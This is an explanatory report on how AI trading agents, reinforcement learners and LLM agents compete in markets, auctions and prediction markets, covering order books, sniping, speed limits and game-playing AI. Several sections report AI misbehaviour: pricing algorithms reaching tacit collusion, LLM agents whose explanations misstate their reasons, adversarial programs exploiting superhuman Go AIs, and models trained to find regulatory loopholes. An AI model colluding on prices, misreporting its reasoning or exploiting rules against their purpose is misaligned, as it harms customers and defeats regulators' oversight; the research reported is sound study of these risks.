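# How AI systems competing in markets, auctions and information systems could disrupt them

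## How markets, auctions and ranking systems work, and which AI systems now act in them

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions, such as placing orders, bidding or setting prices, towards a goal its owner has set. Many agents now compete on behalf of different owners in financial markets, online shops, advertising auctions and the services that rank search results or forecast events. Their competition can make trading cheaper and prices more accurate, but it can also cause crashes, inflated prices and unreliable rankings, even when every agent mostly follows the rules. The effects depend a good deal on how each venue turns offers into outcomes and on what kind of agent makes the offers.

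### The order book

Most stock exchanges run on an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, which the exchange ranks by price and then by arrival time. A trader who is willing to wait can place a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept and stays in the book until someone accepts it. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades immediately against the best offers available, so it suits a trader in a hurry.

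Suppose sellers have three offers standing in the book for some company's shares, and a market order to buy 900 shares arrives. The exchange's software works through the offers from the cheapest upwards:

| Asking price | Shares on offer | Shares the order takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 300 | 300 | 30,300 |
| 102 | 500 | 500 | 51,000 |
| 105 | 200 | 100 | 10,500 |

The buyer pays 91,800, an average of 102 a share. But the last trade took place at 105, and that price now appears on screens and in the data feeds of other traders' programs. The order moved the visible price by about 4% because few shares were for sale near the earlier price, although nothing about the company had changed. A program that treats the last price as news about the company will still react to it.

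Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. This book is liquid enough for an order of 300 shares but not for one of 900. Much of the liquidity in a modern market comes from market makers, traders who keep standing offers both to buy and to sell. The gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller asks is the bid-ask spread. If a market maker has the best offers on both sides, buying at 100 and selling at 101, it earns the spread of 1 whenever one customer sells to it and another buys from it before the price moves. The spread also has to cover adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who knows more or acts sooner.

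People used to do this work. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules turn orders into prices, reports that high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s. These firms' computers place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. The early studies in the survey found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads. The market is vulnerable, though, because most market makers can cancel their offers almost instantly. If the sellers at 101 and 102 withdraw, the same order for 900 shares starts filling at 105 and goes up from there.

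### Auctions

In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction but only the second-highest bid in a second-price auction, so bidders have to decide how much to bid differently in each.

In a second-price auction, the price a winner pays never depends on the winner's own bid, so bidding one's true value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. As Aldridge explains, the economist William Vickrey published this result in 1961. If an item is worth 100 to a bidder and the only rival bids 80, a bid of 100 wins it for 80. A bid of 90 would also win it for 80, so bidding below the item's value saves nothing, and a bid of 75 would lose an item that was worth buying. Bidding 120 instead of 100 would change the result only if the rival bid between 100 and 120, and the bidder would then overpay.

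In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so a bidder who values an item at 100 and bids 100 cannot make a profit. Bidders have to bid less than their value, and how much less depends on the competition. In the textbook case, where every bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 and everyone reasons the same way, the best bid is half of one's value against one rival and four fifths against four rivals. A first-price auction therefore rewards a bidder for predicting how the others will bid, unlike a one-off second-price auction.

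Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one buyer and one seller each know only their own valuation, and the possible valuations overlap, no trading rule can simultaneously complete every worthwhile trade, make honesty each side's best strategy, leave both sides free to walk away, and run without an outside subsidy. In order books, both buyers and sellers keep some strategic reason to misstate what they would accept.

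### Rankings and prediction markets

A ranking system scores each item in a large set for a particular user and shows the few with the highest scores. The score is usually a prediction. A video service might multiply the chance that a viewer clicks by the minutes the viewer would then watch. A clip with a 20% chance of a click and five minutes of viewing would score 1 and rank above a clip with a 5% chance and twelve minutes, which would score 0.6. People seldom look far down a list, so suppliers compete for the few top places by changing whatever the score measures. Advertising systems often combine a ranking with an auction by multiplying each advertiser's bid by the chance of a click. An ad with a bid of $2 a click and a 3% chance of a click is worth 6 cents each time it appears, so it ranks above an ad with a bid of $4 and a 1% chance, which is worth 4 cents.

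In a prediction market, users trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, typically a dollar, if some event happens. A one-dollar contract trading at 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%, and anyone can read that price as a forecast without placing a bet. The subjects range from elections to trivia. At a May 2026 conference, transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky described contracts on which words the US defence secretary would say at the next press conference. The investor commentary *The Last Human Trade* notes that Polymarket, one of the main venues, matches orders through an order book. Its forecasts can therefore have the same problems as prices from thin order books on stock exchanges.

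### Competing strategically within the rules

Competing strategically means choosing an action based on how rivals will probably respond. A shop that cuts its price by 10% gains customers until its rival matches the cut. Before cutting its price, a strategic shop estimates how long the rival will take to match it. Competing within the rules means using only the moves the venue permits, such as orders the exchange accepts, bids in the proper form, and prices any seller may post. Breaking into a rival's server or giving the exchange false records is outside the rules.

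A trading venue's software checks the form of an order, but whether the order is legal also depends on its purpose. An exchange will accept an order that the sender plans to cancel a moment later, even if placing it breaks the law. It is harder to judge whether a sender has broken the law when the sender is a program.

A 1993 experiment gives some reason to doubt that more capable traders make for better markets. As Aldridge recounts, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let "zero-intelligence" traders bid at random in a simulated market. The market came close to the efficiency that human traders achieved, but only when loss-making trades were banned. Most of the efficiency therefore seems to have come from the rules. This is reassuring about markets full of simple machines, but less so about markets full of capable ones, because a random bidder never looks for a weakness in the rules.

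### Three kinds of machine

**Fixed-rule algorithms** follow instructions that engineers wrote in advance. For example, a program might buy a fund that tracks a share index when the price of a futures contract on that index rises and an offer to sell the fund has not yet moved. Firms often retune these programs, and many supply them with statistical predictions, but the programs do not change their own strategies while trading. The fastest compete over microseconds (millionths of a second). IEX, a US exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, which reduces the advantage of speed.

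**Reinforcement learners** are given a goal and find their own rules by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal in the usual way, as finding the policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. For a trading system, the reward is often the return divided by its volatility, so a steady gain counts for more than an erratic one of the same size.

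Q-learning is a simple form of this, and most of the best-known experiments on pricing algorithms use it. The learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a: its running estimate of the payoff, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. After every action it corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and s′ is its new situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for that situation, which is the learner's current estimate of what the future is worth if it acts well from there. The discount factor γ scales that estimate down. Everything inside the square brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the learner corrects in each update.

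A seller's program might have a table that gives a value of 50 to charging a low price after the rival has charged a high one. The program charges the low price and earns a profit of 6. The highest entry for the new situation is 52. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.1, the new estimate of the action's value is 6 + 0.9 × 52 = 52.8. This is 2.8 above the old entry, so the entry rises by a tenth of that, to 50.28. The program repeats this step many thousands of times, occasionally picking an action at random so that it does not settle on the first one that worked.

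The formula has no term for rivals, which affect the learner only through the rewards it collects and the situations that follow. A Q-learner can still behave strategically, because an action slowly loses value in the table if rivals respond in ways that reduce the learner's rewards. Programs can reach tacit collusion this way, keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement. The results are hard to predict when several learners adjust to one another, because the best action for each changes as the others learn.

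**LLM agents** are AI agents that use a large language model to make decisions. The model reads prices, news and its own notes, writes out some reasoning, and then calls software tools to fetch a quote or place an order. The categories overlap somewhat, since developers now also use reinforcement learning to tune language models on trading rewards. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes the main change from earlier automation as a wider scope, because older systems automated a rule or a prediction, while agents can handle the whole sequence from gathering information to executing a trade.

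Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that existing supervision assumes that a firm can inspect the logic behind a decision, that the system's state is the firm's own book of positions, and that a tested version will act the same way again when given the same inputs. None of these assumptions holds for an LLM agent. Its written explanation may misstate why it acted, its state includes beliefs kept in memory from earlier sessions, and it can decide differently on identical inputs.

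These systems also differ in speed. An LLM agent typically takes seconds or minutes to make a decision, because the model has to generate text and wait for its tools. If it takes 30 seconds, a high-frequency program that reacts in 10 microseconds could act three million times in the interval. A reinforcement learner may need a very long training run to learn a policy, but can then apply it in well under a millisecond. An LLM agent is therefore too slow to win a race for a stale price itself, but it can write a program that is fast enough. Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed conference that people on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi were already running AI-written trading programs and using adaptive models to generate new ones.

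### Deployment in late 2026

It is hard to find a dependable figure for how much trading algorithms carry out, partly because it is unclear what should count. A pension fund manager may decide to buy a million shares, for example, and a broker's software may then split the purchase into thousands of small orders. The trading is algorithmic even though a human made the decision. It seems clear that fixed-rule programs have dominated high-speed trading for well over a decade and that newer AI plays a much smaller part. In May 2026 Kedrosky still described its presence as relatively small.

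Small investors got easy access to LLM agents during 2026. In May, the US brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to outside software. In September it announced agents inside its app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers and noted that eToro, Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let users connect agents. PYMNTS reported the Coinbase service in June in *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026).

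Actual use is far smaller than the audience. By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, according to Robinhood (2026). Roberts describes these agents as "transacting", but a tool use can be a price check, and at about 200 uses per account per day, most are probably not trades. The amount of money in agent accounts is a better measure. On the October earnings call, carried in Chinese in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev said that agent accounts held over $250 million. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion held on the whole platform. Tenev also said that use was accelerating. Customers can let the agent trade unsupervised, but by default a person must approve each trade.

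Professional firms have adopted the models widely but given them little authority. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in late November that nearly half of the firms surveyed had generative AI in production. A week earlier, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), in the trade publication Risk.net, gave human traders' reasons for doubting that agents will soon trade by themselves, which were the risk of a rogue agent and the value of relationships between people. The hedge funds in McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* also limit their systems' authority. Man Group's system drafts the rationale for a trade, and at Bridgewater a portfolio manager must sign off on any trade the system suggests.

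Traders have an interest in saying that nobody can replace them, so their view deserves some scepticism. More weight should go to the chief executive of ipushpull, a technology vendor, who also thinks fully autonomous agents will not arrive in financial markets "for quite a long time", as quoted in The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress*. Some of the traders' bosses disagree. In another Risk.net article, *AI could shrink trader roles*, managers at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm identify hedging and bond markets as ready for automation, and one executive raises the possibility of replacing ten traders with eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager.

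AI models' trading performance so far gives firms a reason to wait. In May, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported on 11 public contests in which AI models trade. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two. The models mistimed trades, misjudged how much to stake and traded too often. They also traded differently when given identical instructions. In one contest, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was ready to bet on falling ones, and Qwen borrowed heavily to enlarge its positions. *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes how the trading firm Optiver ran language models through a simulation it uses to test its own traders after six months. Newer models did better than older ones but still fell short of the traders. A typical failure was to adjust a price correctly after one piece of news and then ignore the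 next. Models have improved quickly since the spring, so current ones are probably at least as good as these results suggest.

Almost nobody outside the trading firms can tell what kind of system placed a given order. Public price feeds generally leave out the trader's name. Supervisors see more, because they can use audit trails to reconstruct what a firm ordered and when, but Ren and colleagues point out that for an LLM agent those trails no longer show why. Even the firm may not know exactly what it is running, because the vendor hosting the model may have updated it since the firm tested it. Researchers studying how learning agents compete therefore mostly build artificial markets, and most of the detailed records of real crashes involve older, fixed-rule programs.

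## What superhuman play in games shows about markets, and where the comparison fails

Arguments about capable AI in markets often start from games. Machines became superhuman at Go, poker and several other games by searching for whatever wins under fixed rules. Markets also have written rules, and profit serves as a score, so strong agents may find legal ways to make money that nobody foresaw, including some that the rule writers would have banned had they thought of them. The game results support this conclusion less directly than people tend to assume, but there is now some evidence for it from other sources.

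### How machines learned to win

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Some commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. AlphaGo's network had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. The move turned out to be strong, and professionals have studied it ever since.

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games, then improved through self-play, which is reinforcement learning against copies of itself. Self-play suits Go because the rules fully determine the position after each move and the winner, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly and play millions of practice games without risk.

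An exchange's rulebook covers much less than the rules of a game. It determines how two orders match, but not which orders other people will send. A firm can test a program by replaying last year's order book, but the replay won't show how other traders would have reacted to the program's orders. A trading agent therefore practises in a simulator that is partly guesswork, and some of the strategies that win there will work only because of errors in the simulator.

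Even with a perfect simulator, an AI system may not find strong strategies by searching from scratch. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, after training in which each learning agent played 16,000 matches at a time for 44 days. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) nevertheless describes data from human games as critical to AlphaStar's success. A useful new strategy can require thousands of correct steps in sequence, and random exploration almost never produces them.

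Other programs mastered games with hidden information and more players. Libratus beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017, and Pluribus beat them at six-player tables in 2019. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which people negotiate alliances in ordinary language and often break them. It finished in the top tenth of players who had entered more than one game in an online league. Its developers kept its strategy close to human habits, because a strategy that works well among copies of itself can fail among people who expect different play.

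All of these were specialised systems. General language models are a better guide to the LLM agents now reaching markets, and their results in games are uneven. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten leading models from February 2026 played one another at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and deception. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money over 180,000 hands of poker. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker and came fourth at chess. The developers have since released stronger models, and *PokerSkill* (2026) describes a way for language models to play expert-level poker without extra training or a solver (a program that calculates near-optimal play). The split rankings still suggest that skill at one strategic game is weak evidence of skill at another, and even weaker evidence of skill at trading.

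### A speed limit in StarCraft

StarCraft runs in real time, so a fast enough machine can win without planning well. Earlier programs had issued tens of thousands of commands a minute. After a preliminary version of AlphaStar played two professionals in January 2019, DeepMind (2019) tightened the limits on the program's speed. The final version could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and took about 110 milliseconds to respond to an event on the screen. DeepMind agreed on these limits with professional players and the game's publisher, on the grounds that StarCraft's designers had human reflexes in mind and that removing such constraints "changes the nature of the game".

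The limit on AlphaStar's rate of actions is the closest parallel in games to speed limits in markets, such as the 350-microsecond delay at IEX, and it shows how hard such limits are to make fair. AlphaStar's peak rate was below that of professionals, but people waste many of their actions by repeating the same command, as Rock Paper Shotgun pointed out, so a machine that wastes none can do more with the same number.

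When the researchers raised AlphaStar's speed limit in a simplified version of the training, it played worse. They suggest that it may have concentrated on refining fast manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. It is far from certain that this applies to trading, but if it does, a speed limit could push firms towards cleverer strategies as well as calmer ones. DeepMind could slow its own program because it wanted a fair match, but a trading firm that did so would lose trades to its rivals, so a venue or a regulator has to impose the limit on every firm.

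### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would respond to any position. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

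The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs. Examining more positions helps KataGo only somewhat, as the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

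The weakness has proved hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

| Defence | What a newly trained attacker achieved |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training | Further training of the original attacker raised its win rate from 0% to 92% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other | A fresh attacker won 81% of games, using under 5% of the defender's computing power |
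| Rebuilding the program on a different kind of neural network | The ring attack still worked |

Go should have been an easy case because its rules are simple, each player has few possible moves, and the program was already far stronger than any human.

I would give these results more weight than AlphaGo's 37th move. They show machines finding a legal winning strategy that human players had missed in many centuries of studying the game, and the strategy works by exploiting a particular opponent. A trading agent might likewise profit more from flaws in other traders' programs than from a better estimate of what a company is worth. It would need access to those programs, though, and trading firms guard their code. Small investors' agents are more exposed because many run on commercial language models that anyone can rent and probe. An attacker would still have to guess each customer's instructions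 and identify the agent's orders in an anonymous market.

### Why the guarantee from two-player games does not carry over

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Such games have a safe way to play. Suppose Ann and Ben each secretly choose heads or tails, and Ben pays Ann the amount shown (a minus sign means that Ann pays Ben):

| | Ben chooses heads | Ben chooses tails |
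|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses heads | 3 | −2 |
| Ann chooses tails | −2 | 1 |

If Ann always chooses heads, Ben will learn to choose tails and take 2 points from her every round. Suppose instead that she chooses heads at random with probability p. Her average result is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 when Ben chooses heads, and −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p when he chooses tails. The two are equal when p is 3/8, and Ann then loses an average of 1/8 of a point per round whatever Ben does. With any other p, Ben has a choice that makes her lose more on average. Choosing heads with probability 3/8 is her minimax strategy, the one that makes her worst possible average result as good as it can be. Ben can stop her from doing better than −1/8 by also choosing heads with probability 3/8.

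John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a value. In two-player poker the players take turns in each seat, so the value over both seats is zero and, ignoring fees, a minimax player will not lose to anyone in the long run. Go also has a minimax strategy, but nobody can calculate it because the game has about 10^172 possible positions. KataGo's training only approximates that strategy, so the ring attack can still beat it.

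The guarantee disappears with more players. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But a game may have many equilibria, and if each player picks one separately, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives the example of players on a circle who each want to be as far from the others as possible. With three players, positions at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form an equilibrium, and so do positions at 1, 5 and 9. If one player takes 12 and another takes 1, they end up side by side, although each chose a position from an equilibrium. An equilibrium also does not protect a player when two rivals change their behaviour together.

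Programs can do well without a worst-case guarantee, as Pluribus did. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) likewise found that equilibrium strategies can succeed without one in a three-player game. However, good results against one group of opponents are weaker evidence of how a program will do against a different group, and the traders in a market change all the time.

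Markets also differ from poker because the players can gain together. Suppose two shops each earn 10 if both charge high prices and 6 if both charge low ones, while a shop that undercuts its rival earns 12 and leaves the rival with 3. Low prices are the safe choice, since they guarantee at least 6. But both shops would earn more if they could settle on high prices, and their customers would pay more. Nothing Ann and Ben do can benefit both of them. Better play in a market can also harm people who aren't playing, while in a zero-sum game it harms only the opponent. A trader can always guarantee a result of zero by not trading, but that is little use to a pension fund that has to sell shares to pay pensions.

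### Rules with a purpose

Before they found the ring attack, Wang and colleagues beat KataGo with a trick that depended on how computers score Go. The adversary left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules the stones stopped KataGo from scoring the area. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were over. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and training the adversary further produced the ring attack.

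In a computer match that win stands, but a market has more ways to respond. Courts can punish a trade even if the exchange's software accepted it, because the law broadly bans fraud and manipulation, though the limits of those bans are often unclear. Legislators and exchanges can also amend the rules, because the rules exist to serve a purpose, such as informative prices or cheap trading. But outsiders depend on a market's results more than on a game's. For example, electricity bills can rise when generators exploit a flaw in a power auction.

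In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier developed a general theory of such flaws. He defines a hack as something that follows a system's rules but subverts their intent, so tax loopholes count, and he calls the history of finance "a history of hacks". To find hacks by itself, an AI system needs rules in a form it can process, a goal, and feedback on its progress, all of which Go provides. Schneier expected finance to be the first real-world source of AI-generated hacks because so many of its rules work like algorithms. He expected most other institutions to be protected for a while by the ambiguity of their rules.

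That protection has weakened because language models can work directly from legal text. In TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), three researchers describe how OpenAI's o1 model used the text of the law to devise a new way to reduce tax, without anyone first translating the law into code. A court might still reject the scheme.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test with 72 simulated rule systems. A model read the rules and proposed plans, a second model estimated the results, and reinforcement learning rewarded the plans that scored well. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. For 32 of the systems, the researchers took real regulations and removed later corrections, and the trained model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that those corrections had closed. Without the training, the same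 model found 54% when the researchers sampled many plans from it, so most of the success came from what the model could already do, and it may have read about some of these loopholes before. Memory should help less in the other 40 systems, which were invented, and about a third of the trained model's distinct strategies in those systems matched no loophole that the designers had planted. But a language model did the scoring, and real courts and counterparties might have stopped many of the plans.

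### Can rule writers keep up?

Closing a loophole can take years. One of the regulations in the experiment by Liu and colleagues was Rule 10b5-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which lets executives trade their own company's shares under a plan they made before learning any inside information. The commission adopted the rule in 2000, but executives could start trading soon after making a plan, which invited abuse. The commission did not require a waiting period until December 2022, when it set a minimum of 90 days for directors and officers. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier notes that software companies can fix a flaw in days, while countries usually take years to amend their tax codes, partly because lobbyists defend profitable loopholes. Exchanges can change their own rules faster than countries can amend tax codes, but far more slowly than an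 agent can change its strategy.

Rule writers face a problem of foresight as well as speed. To ban a trick in advance, they have to foresee it, and anyone who could foresee every winning plan of a much stronger player would be just as strong. Liu and colleagues banned each loophole their model found, but the model kept finding subtler loopholes. Broad bans on manipulation avoid some of this problem because a court can apply them to tricks nobody predicted, though only after the damage is done.

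Rule writers can use AI too. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), Schneier expects defenders to gain the advantage in the long run because they can test new rules before adopting them, but he considers the transition dangerous because so many old rules remain in force. A prototype in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) exposed a known kind of tax avoidance in simulation, but its developers found that language models, even larger ones, could not reliably turn legal text into formal rules. The advantage also depends on regulators having tools as good as those of the firms they supervise. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI*, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who studies trading agents, described market regulators as "really outgunned" on technology.

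A toy simulation by Rinesi shows how a gap in capability can defeat a regulator who follows a sensible procedure. Innovators propose random contracts between a company and a customer. Each contract is a small game whose payoffs depend on both sides' choices and on an uncertain state of the world. The regulator works out each contract's Nash equilibria and vetoes the contract if the customer loses money in any of them. The company declines contracts on which it expects a loss. The veto protects customers at first. Rinesi then lets the company learn the state of the world and predict the customer's choice, without the customer or the regulator knowing it can. The company's profits rise, and some customers lose money on contracts the regulator approved.

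In a made-up example, a company puts a customer's savings into one of two funds, each equally likely to be the good one. The customer gains 5 from the good fund and loses 3 from the bad one, while the company loses 2 from the good fund and gains 4 from the bad one. If neither side knows which fund is good, both expect to gain 1, so the customer signs and the regulator has no reason to object. But a company that can tell the funds apart will choose the bad one every time, gaining 4 while the customer loses 3. The contract is the same, but the regulator checked it on the assumption that the company couldn't tell the funds apart.

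Rinesi acknowledges that this result follows directly from how the model was built, so it shows that the outcome is possible but not how often it occurs. The customers in the model also never learn. Real customers who lost money every time would stop signing, and a regulator who looked at results as well as proposals would notice the pattern, though more slowly in a noisy market. The regulator could instead apply the minimax test and veto any contract that would harm customers if the company knew everything. That would block the contract in the example but also many useful ones, since almost any investment or insurance contract looks bad if the seller already knows the outcome.

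## How faster or better-informed traders raise costs for everyone else

A trader who is slightly faster or better informed than everyone else can profit at their expense, even without a loophole. The first to lose is usually a market maker, who recovers the loss by charging every customer a wider spread. Researchers have measured the costs imposed by faster traders better than those imposed by better-informed ones, because exchanges record exactly when each order arrives but not what its sender knew.

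### Sniping a stale offer

Suppose a fund that tracks a share index is worth $100.00, and a market maker is offering to buy it at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01. Futures on the same index then jump in Chicago, and the fund is now worth $100.10. The offer to sell at $100.01 is stale, because it reflects the old value. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel it. Four rival firms' programs detect the jump at the same moment and send orders to buy at $100.01.

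The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order arrives before the market maker's cancellation, the rival pays $100.01 for a share worth $100.10, and the market maker loses the 9-cent difference. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. If all five firms are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in five, because the market maker has to beat all four rivals.

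Nobody in this example had secret information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the problem to exchanges processing messages one at a time. Under that design, the trader whose message arrives first can profit from public news, even if all traders see it simultaneously and have identical equipment.

### How sniping widens the spread

In the model, each fast firm can either make markets or snipe, and the spread settles at the level where both are equally profitable. If market making were more profitable, a sniper would switch to it and offer customers a narrower spread, while market makers would switch to sniping if that were more profitable. The customers are ordinary investors who each trade one share for reasons unrelated to the news.

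Let h be the half-spread, the distance between the asset's value and each of the market maker's two prices. This is what an investor pays to trade a share. Let J be the size of a jump in value, m the average number of investors who trade between one jump and the next, and N the number of fast firms, including the market maker. The average earnings per jump are:

Market maker: m × h − (J − h) × (N − 1)/N

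Each sniper: (J − h)/N

These are equal when m × h = J − h, which gives h = J/(m + 1). With jumps of 10 cents and nine investors per jump, 9h = 10 − h, so h is 1 cent. With five fast firms, the earnings in cents are:

| | From investors | From races | Total per jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker | 9 × 1 = 9 | −9 × 4/5 = −7.2 | 1.8 |
| Each sniper | 0 | 9 × 1/5 = 1.8 | 1.8 |

The formula for h does not depend on the number of firms, so investors pay 9 cents per jump whether there are five fast firms or fifty. With more snipers, the market maker loses more races, but each sniper wins fewer, which makes sniping less attractive relative to making markets.

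Speed is not in the formula either. If every firm halves its reaction time, one of them still arrives first, and the size of the jumps and the number of investors stay the same. A firm that doesn't upgrade when its rivals do will lose every race, so each has a reason to keep spending. If new firms can enter freely, they will enter until the cost of the equipment uses up the profit. In the example, the firms would then spend on speed the full 9 cents per jump that the investors paid.

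Budish and colleagues found much the same pattern in the prices of S&P 500 futures and the largest fund tracking that index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical sniping opportunity shortened from 97 to 7 milliseconds, but competition did not make the opportunities rarer or less profitable. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

In some markets, though, arbitrage profits shrink as traders get faster. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studied cryptocurrency traders who exploit gaps between the price of buying a currency directly and the price of buying it through a third currency. Their trades became steadily faster, as the model predicts, but the profit on each sequence of trades fell. Prices in a young market probably start further out of line, so competition has more to correct.

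### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data show the order that won a race between traders but not the attempts that failed, so they don't show that a race took place. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) includes the failed attempts, because the UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message between the London Stock Exchange and its traders. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages, covering the shares of the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

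The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel the same offer, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The participants' messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first, usually within about 200 microseconds.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's lead was most often 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived later won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races took up only 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

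Snipers won about 90% of the races, and market makers cancelled their offers in time in the other 10%. Six firms won 82% of races and also lost 87%, because several of them took part in most races. These six did about 80% of the sniping but supplied only 42% of the offers that snipers hit, so on balance money moved from slower traders to a handful of very fast ones. In an extension of the 2015 model, a slow firm that leaves an offer standing loses every race for it. An LLM agent would be in the slow firm's position whenever it left a limit order in the book.

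The average race was worth about £2, and a fifth of races lost money within a second. Total race profits came to about 0.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races, which is 50p on a £10,000 trade, or £50,000 for a pension fund that trades £1 billion a year. Investors were paying a little over 3 basis points to trade, so ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by an estimated 17%.

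They also estimate that these races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. This figure is much less certain than the London ones because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London's in 2015. It leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, where firms also race.

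*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that orders at CME, the Chicago derivatives exchange, also arrive within microseconds of one another. Races between traders are the leading explanation, but CME's public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm it. Faster traders also have an advantage in dark pools, trading venues that hide their orders and often copy their prices from public exchanges. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a finding that when those copied prices were out of date, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of the trades.

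### Fast trading that lowers costs

Speed also protects market makers, because one that can cancel within microseconds risks less on each quote and can offer a narrower spread. Aquilina and colleagues accept that computerised trading has, on the whole, made trading cheaper. But most of the improvement seems to date from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people and traders were still competing over milliseconds. Going from 20 microseconds to 10 may bring investors no further benefit.

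Whether fast trading helps or harms seems to depend on which side of the trade the fast firm takes. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2009 Nasdaq data that identified the fast firms, then used it to estimate their activity in 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in fast firms' trading through their own standing offers was associated with 28% lower spreads, while the same increase in their trading against other people's offers was associated with 38% higher spreads. When opportunities for sniping grew, fast firms sniped more and did less market-making, which fits the 2015 model.

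These are associations, and the researchers warn against reading them as precise causal effects. Fast firms may prefer to make markets in shares that are already cheap to trade. The link between fast market making and low spreads grew stronger during the Covid-19 turmoil of 2020, which is some evidence that fast market makers don't always withdraw in bad times. That turmoil lasted months, however, and they may behave differently in a crash that lasts minutes.

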